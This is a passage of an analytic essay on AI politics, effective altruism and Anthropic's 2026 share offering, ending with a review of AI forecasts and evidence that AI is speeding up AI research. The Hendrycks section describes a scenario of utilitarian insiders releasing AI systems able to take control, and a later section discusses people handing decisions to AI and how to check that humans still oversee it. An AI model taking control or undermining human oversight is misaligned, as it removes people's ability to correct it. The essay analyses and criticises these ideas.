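In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a close race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. That total is Stan's and covers two committees, while PaidForPolitics counts $2.3 million from one. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left at the end. Altman had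 said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. That figure needs some care, because cryptocurrency groups supplied about $170 million of the $250 million and suffered the costliest defeat, in Ohio's Senate race (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). White also showed that committees make themselves look powerful by giving small sums to many candidates who are certain to win, then announcing a high success rate. The largest cryptocurrency fund won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were in doubt.

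The results are weak evidence of what voters think of AI regulation, because the advertisements often avoided the subject. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a candidate in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, while its Republican arm promoted one in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that by the end of October the AI committees were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties.

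### Did the campaign change anyone's mind?

On election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, as Stan reports. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thought that anger about data centres had helped the Democrats win control of Congress. People usually vote against data centres because of electricity bills, water or noise, and they can do so without an opinion on whether AI could cause human extinction. This is further evidence against Sacks's theory that donors to AI safety created the public's hostility, because those donors have spent very little on the issue of electricity prices.

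Polls also show widespread concern about AI itself. Forlini reports a Politico finding that 63% of Americans think AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Singer cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than two thirds of respondents were concerned about how fast AI is developing. Forlini also writes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration began its campaign against effective altruism.

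That does not mean the campaign backfired. Forlini wrote nine days after Trump called the danger a hoax, which left hardly any time for an effect to appear, and the public had also just heard about the hacks, Coxon's resignation and the companies' own warnings. Any of these could have raised concern, and the campaign might have kept it slightly lower than it would otherwise have been. To separate these effects, a pollster would have to ask the same people the same question before and after, or run an experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's, but with some participants reading the officials' attacks on the movement and others reading nothing.

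## 2026: The charge that effective altruism is too close to AI companies

The White House accused effective altruists of trying to hold back the AI industry. Other critics, some of them from AI safety itself, thought the movement was too friendly with the industry to hold it back. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading on the stock market, Williams accused the movement in the online magazine AI Frontiers of growing too close to AI companies and being too willing to let AI inherit the future, and called on "humanists" to take the lead instead. Outsiders can check much of the closeness, because it is mostly a matter of money and jobs, but it is harder to check what people at the companies believe about the future.

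AI Frontiers has ties to Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, and in September it had published an essay by Hendrycks about those beliefs, so the two essays are not fully independent judgements. Hendrycks has also had ties to several sides of the dispute, since Open Philanthropy has given grants to his centre and he has worked for xAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

### How shares become grants

An employee of a private company can own valuable shares and still have little to give away, because the shares are hard to sell and a charity can't pay salaries with them. An initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the general public, makes them easier to sell. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, a record. Insiders must wait some months before they can sell. After that, a donor can give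 shares to a charity, which sells them on the exchange for cash.

The table shows the four sums that Anthropic and its people have set aside, all valued at the offering price. The employees' figures are scaled from a *TechCrunch* estimate that Canelakes cites.

| Source | Approximate value at $83 a share | What could delay or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5% of the company | $70 billion | The company has announced no timetable for spending it |
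| Shares that employees have pledged | $20 billion | Most employees must wait up to 180 days |
| Anthropic's matching gifts of up to three shares for each one pledged | $46 billion | Donors can park shares in charitable accounts that have no payout deadline |
| The seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | The pledge is not binding, and the founders must wait up to a year to sell all their shares |

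Anthropic filed its registration statement for the offering with the US securities regulator on 26 October. In it, the company described the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided who will receive the money.

Some of the charitable money expected from Anthropic's IPO will probably go to causes that effective altruists favour. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, recalls sharing a car with Dario Amodei when both were doctoral students and discussing how to investigate which charities do the most good. The article also reports observers' predictions that charities connected to the movement will gain more than most. But according to the US Treasury secretary, at least one founder will also give to Trump Accounts, the administration's savings scheme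 for children, which is not a typical effective altruist cause.

Anthropic controls the Public Benefit Fund. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the fund might make large donations to ordinary non-profits or pay groups of people directly, such as workers harmed by AI. The company promised that none of the fund's Anthropic shares would be used for lobbying or political giving. The promise does not cover founders' and employees' own shares or the company's other money, from which Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic defended that donation by arguing that effective regulation means more scrutiny of companies like itself.

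### What a grant could do to its recipient's judgement

The conflict of interest arises when the money reaches people whose job is to judge Anthropic, for instance by testing its models or advising legislators on how strictly to regulate it.

If the founders keep their pledge, the share price stays at $83, and they give the $112 billion away evenly over ten years, they will give $11.2 billion a year. If a tenth of that goes to AI safety and AI policy, which is a guess, those causes will receive $1.12 billion a year. *Misanthropic Altruism*, a Compact essay hostile to the movement, reports that six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism gave $1.25 billion to all causes combined in 2025. Seven people from one AI company could therefore become by far the largest donors to the field that is supposed to keep watch on AI companies.

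A non-profit that tests AI models and receives 1% of that money would get $11.2 million a year. If it published a finding that permanently lowered Anthropic's share price by 10%, its grant would shrink by about $1.1 million. If the finding annoyed the donors so much that they stopped giving, it would lose the full $11.2 million. Losing the donors' goodwill would therefore cost the non-profit about ten times as much as the fall in the share price, and selling the shares quickly would remove only the smaller risk.

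Donors can have influence without threatening anybody, simply by paying for the work they believe in. Some effective altruists expect Anthropic's shareholders to prefer technical research, which assumes that companies will go on building more powerful AI and can learn to control it. Groups that want to stop the companies would then get little money. The field as a whole would lean towards continuing to build more powerful AI, even if no individual researcher changed their mind.

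Members of the movement have suggested several remedies. Organisations that do sensitive work on AI policy could refuse large gifts from anyone with a stake in an AI company. Donors could make grants long enough to outlast a disagreement, or let an independent body decide on renewal. Funders without AI shares could pay for criticism that shareholders might not fund. These proposals are sensible, but each requires an organisation to turn down money or a donor to give up control.

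Some people appear to take the problem seriously. Dustin Moskovitz dealt with his private interest by transferring his Anthropic stake to a non-profit, though the non-profit will still have more to give away if Anthropic prospers. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. That lesson came from FTX, and it is not yet clear whether they will apply it to Anthropic's money.

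### The founders keep their votes

Anthropic's founders can give away most of their shares without losing control of the company, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The seven founders jointly hold one special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide but pays them nothing. Ordinary shareholders split the other 49.9%, however many shares they own. A founder who gave away 98% of their shares would still have a say over the controlling vote. The arrangement ends if the number of founders in it stays below three for 90 days.

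The pledge would only slightly weaken the founders' financial motive to put profit before safety. Each founder owns about 240 million shares. After giving away 80% of them, each would still have 48 million, worth about $4 billion at the offering price.

The main formal check on the founders is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of Anthropic's board and may not directly hold the company's stock. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that directors of an ordinary company are pushed to serve stockholders' financial interests, because stockholders elect them and can remove or sue them, and because directors are often paid in stock. In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), lawyers who worked on the plan called it "a kind of modest experiment" and explained that a large enough majority of stockholders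 could override the trustees.

That exception matters now. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the registration statement, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the Trust is weakest against the people who run the company. Mowshowitz also thought the Trust looked well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. Its chair, Neil Shah, runs a health charity and used to be a managing director of GiveWell. The other three trustees are the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. One seat is empty. None of the trustees made their name in AI safety, and only Shah has an obvious link to effective altruism, so critics who think the movement secretly runs Anthropic through the Trust have little evidence for it.

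Anthropic's statements to investors further support Williams's complaint. By Mowshowitz's reading, the company played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. It would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would adopt the *Pacing the Frontier* letter's other requests only if the whole industry did. It also presented automating AI research as the core of its business plan, and warned that it would lose to rivals otherwise. Lawyers write registration statements to reassure investors and prevent lawsuits, so the filing is a fairly good guide to what shareholders can now hold the founders to, but a weaker one to what the founders privately fear. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) likewise predicted that the pressure for profits would test the company's promise to put humanity first, and noted that the filing left the company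 some leeway.

### The left-wing critics

Torres regards Anthropic as "basically an EA organization" and was alarmed that the share offering would bring the movement billions of dollars. Torres pointed to Sam Bankman-Fried as the precedent. Bankman-Fried's mentor, William MacAskill, had argued that "earning to give", or taking a very well-paid job to donate more, could be right even at what he called "immoral organizations". The reasoning was that if somebody else would have taken the job anyway, the harm happens regardless and the donations are a pure gain.

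The same reasoning could comfort an employee who thinks AI companies are endangering the world but plans to give away a fortune in shares. It is weaker in AI than in banking, because the leading AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of exceptional researchers. The next person in line may be much less able, and a researcher who is hard to replace does speed up the work.

Torres's account of Anthropic is too simple, though. The founders have not chosen recipients, and Anthropic's leaders deny belonging to the movement. Torres also accuses the movement of hypocrisy, citing an English country house that its main umbrella charity bought for $18.5 million. It is fair to criticize people who rank charities by cost-effectiveness for such a lavish purchase, but the purchase is weak evidence of how they would treat an AI company.

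In October the New Republic published a broader version of the argument. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argued that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Crary (2026) made a gentler point in a talk on philanthropy and big AI companies. Some corporate giving only launders a reputation, as when gas companies advertise their work with conservationists, but she thinks even honest giving can go wrong when donors treat the economy as free of ethical problems. On this view, the sincerity of Anthropic's founders matters less than the fact that seven people may decide how to spend $112 billion. That objection applies to every very large fortune, even one given entirely to malaria nets.

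Jacobin made the narrower charge that effective altruists increasingly fund one another. It mentioned that Manifund, a fundraising body within the movement, had hired Caroline Ellison, Bankman-Fried's former colleague, after her fraud conviction. One hire is weak evidence about where money goes, and a breakdown of grants by cause would be much better.

If Zachary Robinson is right that global health has long received much more money than AI, such a breakdown would favour the movement. Public information about Coefficient Giving is consistent with his claim. It has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014, and in July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion. But $112 billion is 14 times what Coefficient has directed in its history. Past proportions are a poor guide to the future spending of a movement that may soon receive so much money from people who work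 on AI.

Attention has already shifted towards AI. *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*, an essay by a worried sympathiser, describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now say only that they work on AI safety. It argues that they are leaving valuable ideas behind. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, which began as a memo for a meeting of the movement's organisers, rejects both letting the movement fade away and retreating to global health and animal welfare. It proposes that the movement take on more of the problems AGI would bring, including the welfare of AI systems and the concentration of human power. If the movement does so, Robinson's defence will become less true.

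### Should safety-minded staff leave?

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic the month before.

The case for leaving AI companies is that safety staff help them even when trying to restrain them. Customers won't buy a model that misbehaves, so research that makes models follow instructions also makes them easier to sell. Respected safety researchers also improve a company's reputation, and those who stay may gradually adopt the company's views.

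That last worry came up when Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, moved from the movement's largest funder to Anthropic. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that working at the company "might be the best way" for him to help. In the comments, one reader doubted that anyone whose judgement could be swayed by shares was right for the job. Another replied that even honourable people rationalise when it is unclear whether a decision is dangerous, which is nearly always unclear with AI, and that this is why society usually keeps people with large conflicts of interest out of powerful positions. Somebody else had argued that having all your friends and colleagues believe in a company probably biases you more than owning its shares, in which case refusing shares would have removed only part of the problem.

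The defence is that someone has to do the safety work, and that only insiders can do some of it. An outside researcher usually can't change how a company trains its next model or see a dangerous result before release. If every cautious employee left, the incautious ones would make those decisions. Some events support this defence. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so it does sometimes give up revenue for a principle, though its chief executive made that decision and safety staff may have had no influence on it. About 1,300 people were able to sign *Pacing the Frontier* as employees because they had stayed in their jobs.

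But the letter also shows the limits of working from inside. Three months after so many employees asked for a slower pace, Anthropic told investors that it would not slow down alone. Bengio's advice has a similar weakness, because scattered resignations may just create vacancies, even if a single one makes news. People who left together, or said in advance what would make them leave, would have more bargaining power. The best evidence would be the companies' records of when safety staff delayed or changed a release, which outsiders mostly do not have.

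### Hendrycks on utilitarians and happy machines

Hendrycks worries more about employees' moral philosophy than about their shares. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he attacked total utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing, measured as all pleasure minus all suffering. It counts every sentient being's wellbeing equally, whatever its species.

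Hendrycks argues that if some AI systems can feel pleasure, a total utilitarian must count it like anybody else's. If they can also feel far more of it than people can from the same amount of electricity, and companies can make trillions of them, then giving them nearly everything would produce the most total wellbeing. If people were in the way, a total utilitarian would have to favor replacing them. Hendrycks fears that somebody will build a real version of the "utility monster", an imaginary creature of this kind that philosophers have long used as an objection to utilitarianism.

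Hendrycks cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that discusses a compromise in which such machines get 99.99% of all resources and people get 0.01%. He compares the human share to a terrarium, though 0.01% of the stars in our galaxy is at least ten million stars. He is more concerned about what happens if the compromise fails and someone has to choose. He imagines voters deciding to keep humans in charge of everything. Utilitarian employees might regard that as a disaster for future minds and release AI systems able to take control, accepting some risk of human extinction.

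A strict total utilitarian who accepted the suppositions about machine pleasure would have trouble avoiding the conclusion. The evidence that such people are steering AI companies is much weaker than the philosophical argument. Hendrycks lists marriages and a shared house that connect Anthropic's leaders to founders of the movement, but these ties don't show what the leaders would do. He also cites Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals would be comfortable with human extinction because AI will be morally better than people, and another 5% because it will be fitter to survive. These figures are one researcher's estimate rather than survey results, and they cover AI professionals generally, most of whom are not effective altruists.

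Hendrycks does give some examples of people saying such things openly. Matthew Adelstein, who has worked at Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs". Tom Davidson, also of Forethought, wrote that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. Davidson was comparing AI with a single human dictator, as Hendrycks acknowledges, and many people who aren't utilitarians might hesitate over that choice.

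Effective altruists had mixed reactions. One wrote a post, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, recommending the essay as a well-informed criticism that members should be able to answer. Commenters pointed out that the movement is almost obsessively concerned with preventing extinction, and that a utilitarian may doubt that AI can feel anything or suspect that it would mostly suffer. Another commenter observed that a machine with the wrong goals would not maximise anyone's wellbeing, including its own, so even someone who hoped for happy machines would need to solve alignment first. That is a good reason not to rush, but it won't reassure Hendrycks, who fears machines that successfully pursue utilitarian goals.

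His alternative is "Eigenism", which gives more weight to the wellbeing of people you are more closely connected to. Most people do care more about their own children than about strangers. But according to one commenter, a table in the paper on Eigenism gives the family dog about three quarters of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined, which few people's common sense would accept either.

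Hendrycks also wants the government eventually to block the influence of utilitarians inside AI companies, whom he calls an insider threat. Rules about conduct would be safer than a test of beliefs, which would be easy to abuse under an administration that already uses "effective altruism" as an insult. For example, a company can require several people to approve any release of a powerful system. This would stop a reckless utilitarian, a spy or an incompetent employee without inspecting anyone's moral beliefs.

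The available evidence suggests that the effective altruism movement as a whole does not want AI to take over. In one online poll of effective altruists, only 5% wanted to accelerate AI development. But respondents to such polls are not a representative sample, and a few well-placed employees could matter more than thousands of ordinary members.

### Handing decisions to AI

On 25 November, Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and that in many cases it should. The article also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic. Both compete with Anthropic, which had gone public six days earlier, so they had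 a commercial reason as well as a moral one to take that side.

Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

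Many of these claims can be true together. People who take a driverless taxi hand a life-critical task to a machine, but they keep the right to vote on whether such taxis may operate. Some of Amodei's employees may also want to go much further than he does. The report says that some employees predict people will hand over power and that some want them to, which is a different view. It does not establish that the company has adopted either view as policy.

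Amodei's distinction is clear for cars and governments, but many decisions fall between the two. A hospital might let AI decide which patients get intensive care beds, or a court might let it decide who gets bail. Each decision is a task, but thousands of them together amount to a policy. A doctor or judge may keep the legal power to overrule the system but hardly ever use it, because the system is usually right and disagreeing takes time. To find out whether people are still in charge, an inspector would have to check how often they overrule the AI and whether they catch deliberately planted mistakes.

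## Were the claims hype? Predictions compared with the record to December 2026

Many critics have argued for years that nobody is about to build superintelligent AI, and that talk of AGI and extinction is all hype. If nobody is about to build it, the dispute over handing decisions to it matters much less. These critics are rejecting four separate claims: that AI would become very capable, that it would transform the economy, that it would speed up its own development, and that it might escape human control and kill everyone. A forecaster can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another.

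### What the sceptics argued

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper, and the sociologist Alex Hanna of DAIR called "AI" a marketing term for unrelated technologies. They argued that a chatbot strings together likely words and that readers supply any meaning. They expected employers to use such systems mostly to make jobs worse. They also saw little difference between people who promise paradise and people who warn of extinction, since both assume AI is powerful.

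The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor made a case that depends much less on what AI can do. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, and distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to adopt them. In slides of the same title, Narayanan gives the language model as an example of an invention, the AI code editor as a product, and individuals who make simple apps with it as early adopters. Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption lags decades behind capability in fields where mistakes are dangerous, because institutions and regulators change slowly. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors, since they first had to rearrange their factories. High scores on exams and benchmarks are therefore little evidence of economic effects.

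They also distinguish capability from power. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they expect control to stay "primarily in the hands of people and organizations" and more and more human work to consist of supervising AI.

*AI as Normal Technology* expects more of AI than its title suggests. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, understood Narayanan to expect gradual progress over a few decades towards AGI or something very like it, which could then do much of what people do. If that is his view, "normal" is an odd word for the technology. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong.

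Gary Marcus thinks language models are the wrong route to AGI. In summer 2025 he wrote that forecasts of AGI in two to three years "don't even pass the sniff test". He said models hallucinated, planned badly, and could not reliably tell the time, count letters or make legal chess moves. He was "hard-pressed" to find any domain in which they worked without human intervention. But he thinks society should work much harder on AI safety, because even 10 or 20 years is not long.

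Very capable models would count against Bender and Hanna's view, and against Marcus's if they arrived quickly. They would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view only if the economy also changed quickly.

### Eight forecasts with dates

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a sceptical commentary from the same summer, accepted the danger in principle but treated it as remote. It said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. It also quoted two of the forecasts below, one by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge and one from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025.

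| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | "Within thirty years" people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI will be "smarter than any one human" by about the end of next year | End of 2025 | Missed, on any broad test |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | AGI by 2027 | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
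| Terence Tao, mathematician, November 2024 | The hardest problems in the FrontierMath benchmark will "resist AIs for several years at least" | About 2027 or later | Overtaken. A model scored 97.6% on a harder set in September 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | True of Anthropic by September 2026, unproven for the industry |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Agents will be "good at many things but great at helping with AI research" | End of 2025 | Doubtful at the deadline, much more plausible a year later |
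| Brookings, July 2025 | There is "still plenty of time", because agents are nowhere near doing AI research | None | Looks wrong. AI was probably speeding up research at Anthropic within 16 months |
| Marcus, summer 2025 | It "beggars belief" that all of language models' basic weaknesses will be solved in 24 to 36 months | Summer 2027 to summer 2028 | Not yet due. Some weaknesses have shrunk a lot, others remain |

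Eight forecasts that people happen to remember can't show which camp predicts better. Among these eight, Vinge and Musk expected general superhuman intelligence too early, while Tao and Brookings underestimated what models would do within two years.

Some of the boldest claims are missing from the table because nobody can check them. Brookings quotes Yann LeCun and Jacob Browning, who wrote in a 2023 paper that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, even if trained until the heat death of the universe. No result in anybody's lifetime could refute that, just as none could refute a prediction of superintelligence that gives no date. Developers now also train models on images and on the results of running code, so the claim could remain true but become irrelevant.

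### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to Anthropic's securities filing, Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026.

Amodei's 90% forecast was about right for one company, Anthropic. The published figure is for a month a full year after the deadline, so it does not show when Anthropic first passed 90%. Amodei said in October 2025 that many of its teams already had, which would make him only slightly late, but he was judging his own forecast and had no public figures to support the claim.

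The bigger problem is scope, because most listeners would take Amodei's phrase "the code" to mean code in general, and nobody publishes a reliable figure for the whole industry. Anthropic is an unusually favourable place to test the claim, since its engineers build the model, get it before anyone else and work for a company that wants to demonstrate it. At Google, the nearest comparison, AI was also writing most production code by October 2026, according to Decrypt, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes.

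The 90% figure is also hard to interpret. According to the same filing, the code contributed per engineer per day was over 45 times the 2024 level. At 45 times, an engineer who wrote 100 lines a day in 2024 would contribute 4,500, and if Claude wrote exactly 90% of them, the engineer would still type 450 by hand, more than four times as many as before. This is hard to believe, so either Claude's share is nearer 98% or the two figures count different things. AI can also reach 90% without replacing any human work. If an engineer still types 100 lines a day and Claude adds 900, Claude writes 90% of the new code but the engineer types as much as before.

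A 45-fold increase in code need not bring a 45-fold increase in progress. In an analysis that some of his colleagues dispute, Thomas Kwa of METR argues that if coding took up half of a researcher's week and AI made it instantaneous, the work would go at most twice as fast, because the other half would remain. One participant in the discussion of his argument said the extra code might come from a team trying many more ideas with little effort but finding good ones about as often as before.

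Amodei's forecast was therefore much better than his critics thought in the autumn of 2025, when the deadline had just passed and many of them treated it as a joke. Still, the change he predicted came late, and his forecast was too broad. A manager who cut a programming team in March 2025 because of it would have made a mistake.

### Mathematics, software and ordinary work

Claims about AI capabilities have held up best in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis djbinder published on LessWrong in December 2026, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months. The earlier record was four in a year. In November, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis. According to QbitAI, the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026.

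These results are hard to reconcile with the view that a language model only produces plausible text. A computer that checks each step of a proof will reject a false one, however plausible, and about 45% of the papers that OpenAI posted in October came with proof code that a computer could check. Bender and Hanna could answer that the machine still means nothing by its symbols. They may be right, but a proof is valid whether or not its author understood it, and companies have mostly been selling results.

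The failures get much less publicity than the proofs, though. According to the October newsletter *New Math from OpenAI*, OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and posted solutions or progress on only 372 of them, roughly one in eleven, mostly from a single prompt each.

Software has a similar advantage, since a program either passes its tests or does not. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by the programmer Jarred Sumner, describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code to the Rust programming language in 11 days. A year earlier, Marcus had written that he saw no evidence of models outcompeting human scientists and technologists except in menial work such as autocomplete for coding. That judgement was already harsh in 2025 and is now wrong.

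His complaints about planning have also held up poorly. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. He still has a point about hallucination. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, found that when GPT-6.2 Astra did not answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time instead of declining to answer.

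Work that cannot be checked automatically remains harder for AI models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart conclude that the models could "not yet" automate those jobs. The sample is small and comes from one small organisation, but the tasks are closer to most office work than proving a theorem is. The results fit Marcus's prediction that models would do well where developers could generate large amounts of checkable training data, though he underestimated how much mathematics and software that would cover.

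### Growth and jobs

Economic claims have the weakest record so far. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effects of the accompanying stock market boom. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, 0.3% is about $90 billion, not much more than the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised by selling shares that month. The effect is small because companies spend most of the money on imports.

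Construction also raises GDP whether or not anyone finds a good use for what is built. If AI is transforming the economy, each hour of work should be producing noticeably more, but Furman called the signs of that "debatable and not large".

Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was on course to grow 8-fold in 2026. Part of that acceleration comes from adding together two companies that grow at different rates. If OpenAI's revenue triples every year and Anthropic's grows tenfold, the total grows faster each year because Anthropic makes up more of it, even though neither company's own growth rate has changed. The revenue shows that customers want the product, which sceptics who expected it to prove useless have to explain, but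 it doesn't measure how much more those customers produce.

Employment figures point in a similar direction. Revelio Labs, which collects workforce data, found in October 2026 that call centres around the world employed 5.3% fewer people than at their peak in December 2023, after more than a decade of growth. Chatbots are a plausible cause, since the decline began in rich countries at about the time they arrived. But *The Straits Times* reported that the Philippine industry had added about 60,000 workers in 2025. Call-centre work is one of the occupations most exposed to chatbots, and a 5.3% fall in nearly three years, though bad for the people affected, is far smaller than the collapse that some forecasts implied.

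Amodei made the most alarming of those forecasts in May 2025, when he said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The five years end in 2030, so it is too early to call him wrong.

An older forecast shows how such predictions can go wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals kept hiring radiologists, and Hinton later said he had spoken too broadly. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and a hospital needs more than a good model to replace the person who signs the report. The case fits Narayanan and Kapoor's theory very well.

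It also fits the economic figures for 2026, but so does the rival theory. Somebody who expects AI to take over most office work in 2029 would also expect small effects now, since models could not do much of that work until recently. The two theories' predictions differ only over the next few years, and until then a flat productivity figure is poor evidence against either.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

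If AI does more of the work of improving AI, progress could become much faster than the adoption of AI in other fields suggests. Forecasts of sudden superintelligence depend on this acceleration, and until 2026 there was little evidence to test them against.

METR sent a small team into Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about 15 interviews and used internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The team relied mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

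Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said the 1.4 figure may differ from the original result because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic is improving twice as fast as before, AI supplies 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and without it the company would be improving at about 1.2 times its old pace. That is a large effect, but the estimate rests on a chain of other estimates and on tasks with clear answers.

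Outsiders also have to take much of the evidence on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" because it might help other developers go faster. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the same team agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Five days later Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

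Google DeepMind had reported the opposite a month before. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" as its first finding. Its second is that AI had automated some parts of the work while people remained involved. According to Decrypt, Google's internal capability index had risen steadily, and the company attributed Argon's unusually good score to more computing power and investment. At the end of November, though, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

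Both findings could be correct. The companies may use AI differently, and METR's lowest estimates for Anthropic are close to no acceleration. The findings also differ in independence, since Google was assessing itself and METR was assessing another company. Commercial motives do not settle which to believe. A company about to sell shares might want investors to hear that its research is speeding up, but the same finding can trigger the company's own safety rules and attract regulators.

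AI can speed up a research team without being able to replace it. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. After experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. The test used only one human technique for comparison, and a different choice could have given a very different score.

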